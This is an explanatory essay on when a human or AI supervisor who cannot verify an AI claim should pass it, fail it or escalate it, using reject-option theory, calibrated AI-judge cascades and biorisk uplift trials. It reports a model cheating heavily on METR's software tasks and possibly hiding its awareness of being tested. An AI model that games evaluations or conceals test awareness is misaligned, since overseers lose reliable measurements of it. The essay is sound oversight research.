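# When a supervisor cannot verify an AI claim: abstention, escalation and the withheld verdict

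## What it means for a supervisor to be unable to verify a claim

AI developers ask people, and increasingly other AI systems, to approve claims about what a model can do or about work it has produced. A supervisor may have to confirm that a model cannot help someone build a weapon, or that a long mathematical proof is correct. Sometimes they lack the knowledge, evidence or access to check. They can still answer yes or no, and someone is usually waiting for that answer. They can also decline to answer, record why, and pass the question to someone better able to check. Machine-learning researchers call this choice abstention, or the reject option.

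In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release a model, and its safety team has written that the model gives novices no useful help with pathogens. Company rules require a reviewer to sign the statement before the release. The reviewer is a capable software engineer but not a virologist. She has a file of test results and one week to review it.

The safety team is the claimant because it wants the statement accepted. An AI system is the claimant when it vouches for its own proof or code. The reviewer is the supervisor, though an AI model could also fill that role. The decision-maker is the executive who will release the model or hold it back. One reason to keep the executive's job separate from the reviewer's is that he may weigh revenue and competitors, while she only has to report what the evidence supports.

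The supervisor can return a pass if the evidence establishes that the claim is true, or a fail if it establishes that the claim is false. If it does neither, she can abstain and record a withheld verdict with her reasons. How strong the evidence must be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A fail is a finding about the model, in this case that it does help novices. A withheld verdict also stops short of approval, so people easily confuse it with a fail, but it means only that the review did not settle whether the claim is true.

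### Finding a claim plausible

If the reviewer believes the safety team's file because it reads well, she has found the claim plausible but has not verified it. To verify it, she needs a check that would probably have come out differently if the claim were false. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) builds this requirement into a procedure for people reviewing a model's answer. Acceptance depends only on passed checks, not on eloquence, and each check has a bounded chance of letting a false claim through.

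Experimental evidence supports being this strict. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had a strong language model argue for an answer to a weaker model, which questioned it and then decided. In one version, open consultancy, the strong model chose which answer to defend. The judge was equally convinced whether the strong model had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so its conviction was no evidence that the answer was right. The models date from 2024 and the judges were machines, so the exact result may not carry over to the reviewer, but the danger of being convinced by a wrong answer plainly does.

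A plausible reading can also mislead when nobody is trying to persuade. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. One task was to assemble DNA fragments. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, Hong and colleagues counted 56 as having requested the right ones, but only 12 finished the task. The natural reading is that the advice was good but the novices lacked the manual skill to carry it out.

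Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks. Many participants had requested several fragments, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had worked with both the right fragments and a method that could succeed. Twelve successes is 41% of those 29 people, compared with 21% of 56. Bad advice from the models may therefore explain part of what looked like a lack of manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several consequential mistakes. A reviewer who had approved a claim because "the hard part is the lab work" would have relied on a barrier that may have been partly a defect of last year's models.

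### No evidence of danger, and evidence of no danger

The headline result of the same trial does not establish that AI gave no help. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter and also with AI multiplying them by about two and a half.

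Halsey (2025) tells his fellow biologists in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a conventional significance test can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favour. Repeating a study doesn't necessarily help. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) points out that two studies in a row will nearly always find nothing significant if both are small enough. An early laboratory pilot by the AI developer Anthropic had eight participants and found no sign that its model helped. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that the pilot gave no strong evidence in either direction.

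In a later analysis of the larger trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An effect well above that upper limit therefore looks unlikely for mid-2025 models. This is some evidence of limited danger for those models and tasks, but it is much weaker than a rule-out, meaning a finding that a model lacks the dangerous capability altogether.

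OpenAI and Anthropic have both been in the reviewer's position, unable to show whether one of their own models was dangerous or safe. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It added that the company's tests set only a lower bound on what the model could do, because better prompting or further training might bring out more. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the company's stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3. Its reasoning, quoted by Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI, was that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

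### Why a check can be out of reach

Supervisors can be unable to verify a claim for different reasons, and the reason determines what would help. Another month would help a supervisor who is short of time, but not one who is checking a claim with no clear meaning.

Most obviously, the engineer lacks expertise. Her file might contain both the laboratory trial, with its null result, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. A virologist could argue about which result is closer to the real threat, but she can only notice that they disagree. Calling in a specialist would help, though perhaps less than it once did. Anthropic reports that within a year Claude went from below world-class experts to comfortably above them on a test of virology troubleshooting in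 which the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

Expertise does not help a supervisor check a claim when the evidence does not exist. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, explains in *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (RAND, 2026) that the whole path from a question put to a model to an attack is very hard to test, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. In other cases the evidence exists but the supervisor cannot access it. Outside specialists tested the model for SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) with OpenAI's filters on hazardous biology questions turned off. A reviewer with access only to the filtered product would see refusals and could not tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the filter was blocking it.

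Evidence can also be plentiful but misleading. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure the same GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup, and R&D World reported that the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

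A related problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor did. This could equally mean that the model recognises tests less often or that it recognises them without saying so in its visible reasoning, and a supervisor cannot tell which from the number of mentions.

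Some claims are too vague to test, including the reviewer's own, which doesn't define "useful" help. Halsey recommends deciding on the smallest effect that would matter before looking at the data. His example compares the heart rates of red deer when walking and when rutting, with ten beats a minute as the smallest difference of interest. One test checks whether the data exclude a difference above ten, and another whether they exclude a difference below minus ten. In his first scenario the two p-values are 0.003 and 0.01, and he concludes that any difference is too small to matter. In his second they are 0.003 and 0.437, so he withholds a verdict and concludes only that he needs more data.

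The safety team could also claim that the model raises a novice's chance of completing the workflow by less than half. The reviewer would then know what counts as a pass, and would see that the trial falls short because its interval reaches 2.62. However, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote a researcher who said of limits on automated AI research, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that prompted it. Similarly, completing a laboratory workflow is testable, but it is only a proxy for what the company fears.

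Finally, a supervisor may have the competence and evidence to verify a claim but not the time. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. An experienced engineer could understand any page of that code but would not have time to read all of it. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who admits, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

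### Coverage and selective risk

A supervisor who abstains needs a scorecard that takes the abstentions into account. Suppose the reviewer receives 100 claims over a year. She gives a verdict on 80 and withholds it on 20. Later evidence shows that 4 of her 80 verdicts were wrong. Two figures describe her record:

Coverage = claims judged ÷ all claims = 80 ÷ 100 = 80%

Selective risk = wrong verdicts ÷ claims judged = 4 ÷ 80 = 5%

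The denominator of the second figure is 80, not 100, because a withheld verdict cannot be wrong in the way a pass or a fail can. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, in which the case goes through without being flagged for a second look.

Coverage and selective risk mean little on their own. A reviewer who judges one easy claim and abstains on 99 may have a selective risk of zero and still be no use. Reducing selective risk usually means reducing coverage too. Suppose our reviewer becomes stricter and withholds 30 more verdicts, which include 3 of her 4 errors. Her coverage falls from 80% to 50%, and her selective risk falls from 5% to 1 in 50, or 2%. Had she picked the 30 at random, she would have lost the same coverage and her error rate would, on average, have stayed at 5%, because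 abstention lowers the error rate only when it falls disproportionately on claims she would have got wrong.

In practice, abstaining does not always improve accuracy. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave AI models of different sizes the same 300 claims with the same evidence. The larger models declined to decide far more often than the smallest, but were no more accurate when they did decide.

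The general definition allows some errors to count more than others. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), g equals 1 when the system gives a verdict and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the average of g, and selective risk is the average of g times the loss from each verdict, divided by coverage. If every error has a loss of 1 and every correct verdict has a loss of 0, this reduces to the sums above. A company could instead assign a greater loss to wrongly passing a dangerous model than to wrongly failing a harmless one.

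Both figures describe a practice over many claims, so a selective risk of 5% does not mean the pathogen claim has a 95% chance of being true, particularly if that claim is harder than the ones behind the figure. Measuring selective risk also requires someone to learn eventually which verdicts were wrong, which is difficult when nobody could verify the claims.

### Scalable oversight and AI judges

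Claims become harder to verify as AI systems become more capable than the people who check them. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe it as asking whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system, even if the overseer cannot reproduce the work being assessed. Computer science offers some encouragement. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) draws on proof systems in which a powerful, untrusted "prover" convinces a weak "verifier" that the output of a hard computation is correct. But a claim such as "no useful help with pathogens" is not the output of a computation, and claims of that sort may become harder to check as the work itself gets harder. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers well before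 that output exceeds expert understanding. They also find no documented case of a frontier developer using these oversight methods in production.

One response is to have an AI system judge the claim. An AI judge is a model, usually a language model, that reads a claim with the evidence for it and returns a verdict. The judges that Pavlíček and colleagues tested could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting, or was not enough to decide, so they could withhold a verdict. AI judges work quickly and without tiring, which helps most when the supervisor lacks the time to check a claim.

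Researchers also use weak AI judges as stand-ins for people, to study the gap between supervisor and claimant before it becomes unmanageable. Kenton and colleagues gave some judges less evidence than the stronger models, by hiding an article those models had read, and gave others the same information but used judges with less expertise. Having two strong models argue against each other made judges more accurate than they were unaided when they lacked evidence, but the results were mixed when they lacked only expertise. The engineer reviewing the pathogen claim lacks both. If she delegates to an AI judge, she may also be unable to verify that the judge is reliable on questions of this kind.

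## Deciding whether to judge or to decline

The engineer with the pathogen file can pass the claim, fail it, or decline to judge it and send it to a virologist. Declining takes up the virologist's time and delays the release, and the virologist may also be wrong. Whether to decline depends on how likely the claim is to be false and how much harm each mistake would do. A rule from early research on machine reading combines these two factors.

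### Chow's rule

The rule comes from C. K. Chow of the computer maker Burroughs, who wanted machines to read printed characters damaged by wear or noise. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) assigned weights in advance to the consequences of the machine's decisions and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Highleyman (1962) credited him with the general solution. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) then derived how such a system's error rate relates to how often it declines to answer.

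The expected loss of a decision is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Let p be the probability that the safety team's claim is false and the model does help novices. Suppose that a wrong pass has a loss of 100, because a dangerous model reaches the public, and that a wrong fail has a loss of 10, because the company holds back a safe one. A correct verdict has no loss. Escalating has an expected loss of 3, made up of 2 for the expert's time and 1 for the expert's possible mistakes. Only the ratios between these numbers matter.

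A pass is wrong only if the claim is false, so its expected loss is 100p. A fail is wrong only if the claim is true, so its expected loss is 10(1 − p). The reviewer chooses whichever of the three options has the lowest expected loss:

- Passing beats escalating when 100p < 3, which means p < 0.03.
- Failing beats escalating when 10(1 − p) < 3, which means p > 0.70.
- Between 0.03 and 0.70, escalating is cheapest.

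| p | Pass | Fail | Escalate | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 9.8 | 3 | Pass |
| 0.20 | 20 | 8 | 3 | Escalate |
| 0.90 | 90 | 1 | 3 | Fail |

The reviewer must be 97% sure that the claim is true before she passes it, but only 70% sure that it is false before she fails it, because a wrong pass carries a larger penalty than a wrong fail. If the penalty for a wrong pass is 1,000, the lower limit falls to 0.003 and she must be 99.7% sure that the claim is true to pass it.

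The upper limit stays at 0.70 in that case only if escalating still costs 3, which is doubtful. As Pavlíček and colleagues note, a fixed penalty for declining assumes that the next decision-maker's loss is constant. Suppose the virologist wrongly passes 1 in 100 false claims and wrongly fails 1 in 10 true ones. At the original costs, the expected cost of these mistakes is 1 whether the claim is true or false, which could explain the figure of 1. When a wrong pass costs 1,000, the expected cost rises to 10 for a false claim but stays at 1 for a true one. Escalating then costs 3 + 9p, where p is the probability that the claim is false. The lower limit hardly moves, but the upper limit falls from 0.70 to about 0.37. The reviewer should therefore fail claims at a lower probability of falsehood, because the virologist might pass a false one by mistake.

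Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the rule for any number of verdicts and any losses. The supervisor finds the verdict with the lowest expected loss, gives it if that loss is less than the loss from declining, and declines if it is greater.

A company that cannot put an expert's hours and a biological risk in the same units has two alternatives. It can fix the highest selective risk it will accept and judge as many claims as it can within that limit, or fix a minimum coverage and make the selective risk as low as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both alternatives lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, in which the supervisor judges the claims with an expected loss below some threshold and declines the rest. The company must still say how much worse a wrong pass is than a wrong fail, because selective risk is an average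 of the losses from these errors.

### When the supervisor cannot estimate p

The reviewer needs to know only the range p falls in, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a case in which both kinds of error carry the same penalty and declining carries a fifth of that penalty. The reviewer can then give an answer if its probability is known to be above 0.8, whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96.

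Near a limit, though, a small error in the estimate can change the decision. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the exact probabilities that Chow's rule needs are impossible to know in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule stops being optimal when the estimates contain errors. In the pathogen example, the reviewer should pass the claim if p is 0.02 and escalate it if p is 0.04. I doubt anyone could tell those values apart after a week with the file, and at the higher cost of a wrong pass she would have to tell 0.002 from 0.004.

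Often she can say only that p lies between 0.01 and 0.40. She can then find each option's worst expected loss within that range and choose the option for which it is smallest. Decision theorists call this minimax reasoning. The worst expected loss is 40 for passing, when p is 0.40, and 9.9 for failing, when p is 0.01. Escalating has an expected loss of 3 whatever the value of p, so she escalates without having to settle on one.

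The worst-case rule is appealing when the claim concerns a dangerous capability, because a reviewer under pressure cannot pass it by picking a convenient number from the range. But the rule leads to escalating almost everything. The engineer passes a claim only if the top of her range is below 0.03, and fails it only if the bottom is above 0.70. A reviewer who thinks p is probably 0.01 but cannot exclude 0.05 has to escalate, as does one who knows nothing. If every reviewer in a company worked this way, the experts would soon have a backlog, which would raise the cost of escalating. Once that cost exceeded 9.9, the same rule would require the engineer to fail the claim instead.

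The fact-checking experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues gives some idea of how much excessive caution can reduce accuracy. Their 27-billion-parameter judge gave a verdict of too little information on 151 of 300 claims, compared with 93 for a 9-billion-parameter judge from the same family. The larger judge was right on 156 claims overall, and the smaller one on 186. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that "this reluctance costs more than it saves".

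That conclusion depends on their scoring, which treats a needless abstention as no better than a wrong verdict. The larger judge declined 58 more claims than the smaller one and gave 22 fewer wrong verdicts (28 against 50). This is an improvement if declining a claim is less than about 0.38 times as bad as a wrong verdict. With the pathogen weights, declining is 0.03 times as bad as a wrong pass and 0.3 times as bad as a wrong fail, so the larger judge would do better.

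### Whether another opinion could change the decision

A better reply to the objection is to escalate only when the answer could change the decision. In decision analysis, the value of information is the expected benefit of learning something before making a choice. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the concept to work by Schlaifer in 1959. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains that information has value only if it changes the decision. The lecture notes for *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, apply this to experts, explaining that a client who would do the same thing whatever the expert reported is equally well off without the expert.

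An expert's opinion is worth at most the value of perfect information, which is the expected loss of the best verdict available now minus the expected loss once the truth is known. In the pathogen example the second loss is zero, so the value is the smaller of 100p and 10(1 − p). At p = 0.20 it is 8, well above the virologist's fee of 2. At p = 0.01 it is only 1, so even an infallible virologist would not be worth the fee. The value peaks at about 9.1, when p is 1/11 and passing and failing have the same expected loss, so no second opinion on this claim is worth more than that.

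This calculation needs p, which the reviewer may not know. She can still ask whether the company would act differently depending on the virologist's answer. If the executive has already decided to release the model with the strictest safeguards either way, the answer won't affect this release. It also won't affect the release if the virologist would have only the same inconclusive trial to go on and would return the claim unresolved. These questions rule out escalation only in clear cases, so a cautious reviewer will still escalate often.

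Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two limits for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower limit, treat without testing if it is above the upper limit, and test only if it is between the two. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows how both limits depend on the test's accuracy.

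Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, give an example in which treatment is worthwhile if the probability of disease is above 2%. In the example, a negative test result cuts the odds of disease to a tenth. They find from a chart that a patient who starts above 20% will still be above 2% after a negative result (exact arithmetic gives a starting point of 17%). The doctor should treat such a patient whatever the test shows.

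The engineer can use the same arithmetic to decide when to skip a test. Suppose no virologist is available, so she should pass the claim if p is below 1/11 and fail it otherwise. She could order an in-house test that catches nine out of ten dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result would cut the odds that the claim is false to a tenth of what they were. If she already thinks the claim is more likely false than true, even a clean result would leave p above 1/11, so she should fail the claim without running the test.

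### Questions to ask before judging

Few reviewers are likely to do these calculations. *The threshold model revisited* reports that clinicians do not widely use the threshold model at the bedside, and that physicians act at probabilities above or below the ones it prescribes. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* uses the model to explain how health professionals decide whether to refer a patient, rather than to tell them what to do. A list of questions is probably more practical for someone reviewing an AI claim.

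Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for a model to decline a case, and both apply to human reviewers. The case may be novel, meaning unlike anything in the training data, or ambiguous, meaning familiar in kind but one the model cannot reliably work out. A separate filter can catch novelty before the model attempts the case, whereas detecting ambiguity usually requires the model's own output. A reviewer can likewise check for novelty before she opens the file, but will need a first reading to tell whether the case is ambiguous.

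- What result would make me fail this claim? If she cannot name one, the claim is too vague to review. It should go back to the safety team for rewording, since a virologist could not test it either.
- Could I tell a true claim from a well-made false one? A colleague could find out by altering an old file so that its conclusion no longer follows, and seeing whether she notices. If she does not, reading such a file should leave her estimate of p where it was.
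- Have I judged known cases of this kind correctly? Ten correct verdicts in a row are less reassuring than they sound, because a reviewer who is wrong a quarter of the time would manage that about once in 18 attempts. With a larger set of known cases, it is possible to set a threshold that carries a statistical guarantee, as Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do for AI judges.
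- Is this claim like those cases? Hendrickx and colleagues include gradual drift and deliberately misleading examples among the reasons why new cases differ from old ones. Experience with mid-2025 models could mislead her about 2026 models.
- Does the evidence that would settle the claim exist, and can I see it? If somebody else has it, she should send the claim to them or ask for access. If nobody has it, the claim needs a new test.
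- Would the results look different if the model had recognised the test or cheated on it? If not, she should discount them.
- Could I finish the check if I had longer? An extra week for the engineer may cost less than a virologist.

A bad answer to one of these questions does not always mean that she should decline, since some of the problems have simpler remedies. But reading more does not always help. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that extra training data will not resolve an ambiguous case if the data leave out the feature that determines the answer. Similarly, a reviewer cannot settle a claim by reading more of a file that omits the decisive experiment.

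### When declining is wrong

Declining is a mistake when the delay would do more harm than a wrong verdict. Boyles and colleagues describe an extreme case, tuberculous meningitis, which kills nearly everyone who goes untreated. Delay makes death more likely even among those who are treated. The most accurate test, a culture, detects the bacterium in only about half of adults with the disease and takes too long to guide the first decision, so doctors often have to treat patients before they can confirm the diagnosis.

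How long clinicians can wait depends on how stable the patient is. Boyles and colleagues cite the only study that had tried to measure the probability of disease at which clinicians would start treatment with no further tests available. For the same disease, that threshold was 51.4% for a very stable patient and 0% for a very unstable one. The study covered only adults who also had HIV, and it recorded clinicians' preferences rather than which policy saved more lives.

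An AI claim can be urgent in a similar way. Suppose a model has written a patch for a security hole that attackers are already using, and claims that the patch works. The system stays exposed while the claim waits for an expert. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, which concerns tests of toxic chemicals, weighs the duration of a test as well as its cost. In the pathogen example, if delay added a loss of 7, the total loss from escalating would rise from 3 to 10. That is above the ceiling of 9.1, so declining would not have the lowest expected loss at any value of p. A company that is eager to release a model will also say that delay is harmful, so the estimate of that harm should come from someone other than the claimant.

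Declining also achieves little when no better reviewer exists. If the engineer knows as much about the claim as anyone the company can reach, a bare refusal leaves the decision to an executive who knows less. She should tell him which option has the lower expected loss and how sure she is. At p = 0.10, passing has an expected loss of 10 and failing has one of 9, so she should advise him to hold back the model even though she thinks it is probably safe. She must make clear that her advice is based on the large loss from a wrong pass, not on a finding that the model helps novices.

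Finally, a supervisor should not decline when the evidence already supports a fail, even if withholding the verdict would avoid having to tell the safety team that they were wrong. A supervisor who could never confirm a claim may still be able to refute it. The engineer cannot establish that the model gives novices no useful help with pathogens, but a few reproducible sessions in which it plainly does would be enough to fail the claim. Someone who finds an invalid step on page 3 of a proof can reject the proof as written without understanding the other forty pages. At p = 0.90, failing the pathogen claim has an expected loss of 1, compared with 3 for sending it to the virologist.

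## Setting a threshold for declining with a known error rate

When the engineer cannot estimate the probability that Chow's rule requires, the company can set a limit on selective risk. It then uses a calibration set, cases with known answers, to find how confident a judge must be to stay within that limit. Jung and colleagues developed a method for this in *Trust or Escalate*. Their AI judge reads two AI-written answers to the same question and predicts which one most people would prefer. It gives a verdict if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise declines. The same arithmetic would work for a human reviewer who recorded her confidence before each verdict.

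### Raw confidence scores

A language model acting as a judge can supply two confidence scores with almost no extra computation: the probability it assigns to its verdict and the number it gives when asked how sure it is. Jung and colleagues compared both scores with how often the judge matched the majority of human annotators. On a benchmark of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo matched the majority 72% of the time. Both of its scores missed the true rate of agreement by about 22 percentage points on average, mainly because the model was overconfident. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, the gaps were 37 and 41 points. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are out of date, but relying on an overconfident judge's scores would be just as unsafe today.

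To compute their replacement score, they ask the model to predict the choices of five annotators, using a separate prompt for each with five examples of that person's past choices. The score is the average probability that the five predictions give to the favoured answer, so it falls when the simulated annotators disagree. This cut GPT-4-turbo's average gap from about 22 points to under 10. Prompts with randomly assigned choices had already reduced the gap to 11 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on imitating real people. It may have come mainly from putting the question to the model in several different ways.

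### Testing from the strictest threshold down

To find out how often a judge with a confidence of 0.9 is wrong, which even a good score does not show, Jung and colleagues used 500 comparisons with known human choices. At any confidence threshold, they could count how many of these cases the judge would have decided and how many of those verdicts were wrong.

The observed error rate could be low by luck, so they calculated an upper bound on the true one. Suppose the judge made k errors in n judged cases. The bound is the largest error rate R for which

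P(k or fewer errors in n cases, if the true error rate is R) ≥ δ

where δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, after the two authors who published it in 1934. It is exact in the sense that it uses the binomial distribution itself, not an approximation that fails when errors are rare.

The method then tries thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stops as soon as the bound exceeds the acceptable error rate. In this invented example with 500 calibration cases, the highest acceptable error rate is 10% and δ is also 10%:

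| Threshold | Cases judged | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 6.6% | Continue |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% | Continue |
| 0.85 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 10.4% | Stop |

The judge will use the threshold of 0.90 and will probably give a verdict on about 40% of future cases. At 0.85, the observed error rate is still below 10%, but 300 cases are too few to rule out a true rate slightly above 10%.

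The fixed order matters because each test has some chance of approving a threshold that is too lenient. A company that tried fifty thresholds and kept whichever gave the most coverage would have up to fifty chances of making this mistake. In a fixed sequence, the method can end on a bad threshold only if it first approves the earliest bad one on the list, and the probability of that is at most δ. Jung and colleagues took this procedure, called fixed-sequence testing, from the statistics of clinical trials. The first threshold must leave enough cases to test. With both limits at 10%, even a judge that made no errors would need 22 cases above the threshold, and with fewer the procedure would stop at once.

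The resulting guarantee is

P(judge agrees with the human majority | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ

λ is the chosen threshold and α is the highest acceptable selective risk. The second probability concerns the calibration set, which may be unrepresentative by chance. If a company set up 100 judges this way, each with its own calibration set and a δ of 10%, it should expect no more than about ten to have a selective risk above α.

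### A cascade from cheap to strong judges

A case that one judge declines can go to a stronger one. Jung and colleagues started with the cheap Mistral-7B, sent its declined cases to GPT-3.5-turbo, and sent those still undecided to GPT-4-turbo. Cases that GPT-4-turbo also declined received no verdict. The method calibrates each later judge only on the cases that earlier judges declined, because these are likely to be harder than average. It also divides δ equally among the judges. With three judges and a δ of 10%, each threshold has at most a 3.3% chance of being too lenient, so the chance that any of them is too lenient is at most 10%. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it can exceed the limit only if at least one judge's rate does.

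In one test, the judges chose the better of two summaries of an online post. The target was 90% agreement with people, and Jung and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases:

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo with an uncalibrated threshold of 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo with a threshold based on the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
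| Calibrated cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |

With δ at 10%, the cascade should have met the target in at least 90% of runs, and it did. The method in the middle row also used the 500 calibration cases but relied on the observed error rate instead of the upper bound. It judged almost the same share of cases but missed the target in more than half of the runs. Using the bound therefore made the result far more reliable with very little loss of coverage. The cascade still left 44% of the comparisons without a verdict, even though agreeing with people about summaries is a modest task.

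Some of those comparisons may have had no clear answer. In a separate test on chatbot answers, Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each of 600 comparisons. On average, 90% of annotators chose the majority answer when the cascade gave a verdict, compared with 82% when it declined. A stronger judge would not help much with questions on which people disagree.

The method has done less well in later tests. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, tested it with newer open models on eight combinations of two cascades and four datasets. The method should again have met its target, here 85% agreement, in at least 90% of runs, but it did so for only two combinations. In the worst, it met the target in 37.0% of runs. A confidence score that Jin and colleagues trained improved all eight results but still met the 90% requirement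 for only two.

Jin and colleagues blame the missed targets on confidence scores that do not rise steadily with human agreement, but this is probably not the whole explanation. For a single judge and a list of thresholds fixed in advance, the stopping rule keeps the risk at δ even if the scores are badly ordered, so a poor score should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee. Chance could explain some missed targets, because a judge whose true error rate is just inside the limit will sometimes exceed it in a finite test, but it is unlikely to explain a success rate of 37%. Until someone finds the cause, a company that uses the method should set aside some cases with known answers and check that the promised error rate holds on them.

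### Searching for evidence before abstaining

A stronger judge may lack the same fact as a weaker one. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, let the judge look for evidence before it declines. Their judge reads a factual question and another model's answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. Its uncertainty score is highest when it gives "true" and "false" equal probability and falls to zero when it is certain of either. If U₁ is its uncertainty when it relies on memory, U₂ is its uncertainty after a web search, and t₁ and t₂ are the two thresholds, the routing rule is:

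- If U₁ ≤ t₁, give the verdict from memory.
- If U₁ > t₁, search the web, add the top three results to the prompt and judge again. If U₂ ≤ t₂, give the new verdict.
- Otherwise, abstain.

Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges on two models' answers to 2,000 questions from each of four question sets. They used half of the questions for calibration, set δ at 5% and repeated the test on 100 random splits. The average error rate stayed at or below the limit for every combination of judge, answering model and question set. This is a weaker check than counting the splits that met the limit, because the average can be within the limit even if some splits exceed it.

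Allowing a search greatly increased coverage. With an error limit of 20%, one judge's coverage rose from 7% to 82% on a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Badshah and colleagues attribute the gains to the evidence from the search, but on a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, much of the gain seems to have come from the change of prompt. The same judge covered 5% of those cases from memory and 74% with the search, and it still covered 57% when they gave it the search prompt without any search results.

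An error limit of 20% would be far too high for a claim about pathogens. When Badshah and colleagues lowered the limit to 5%, no judge gave a verdict on more than 21% of the questions in any set, and most gave almost no verdicts.

Their proof also covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas their method searches many pairs and keeps the one with the most coverage. With 1,000 calibration cases there may be a million pairs, and some could appear safe by luck. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a corrected version, which divides δ by the number of pairs. Showing that the error rate is below 5% takes at least 59 judged cases without an error for a single pair, and at least 328 after correcting for a million pairs.

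The correction can greatly reduce coverage. Badshah and colleagues report its effect for only one pairing of judge and answering model. There, the corrected version judged nothing at a limit of 5%, and at 10%, coverage on a set of trivia questions fell from 63% to 1%. They argue that the correction is much too severe, because neighbouring pairs of thresholds select nearly the same cases. Their main results use the uncorrected version, so they show that the method worked on these questions but do not carry the full guarantee. A company could avoid most of the loss of coverage by choosing the pair on one set of known cases and calculating the bound on another, since it would then be testing only one pair.

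Badshah and colleagues describe abstention as flagging a case for human review, but no person carried out this last step of the routing rule. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a person would have judged the flagged cases better, or that reviewers could have kept up with them.

### How many known cases high stakes require

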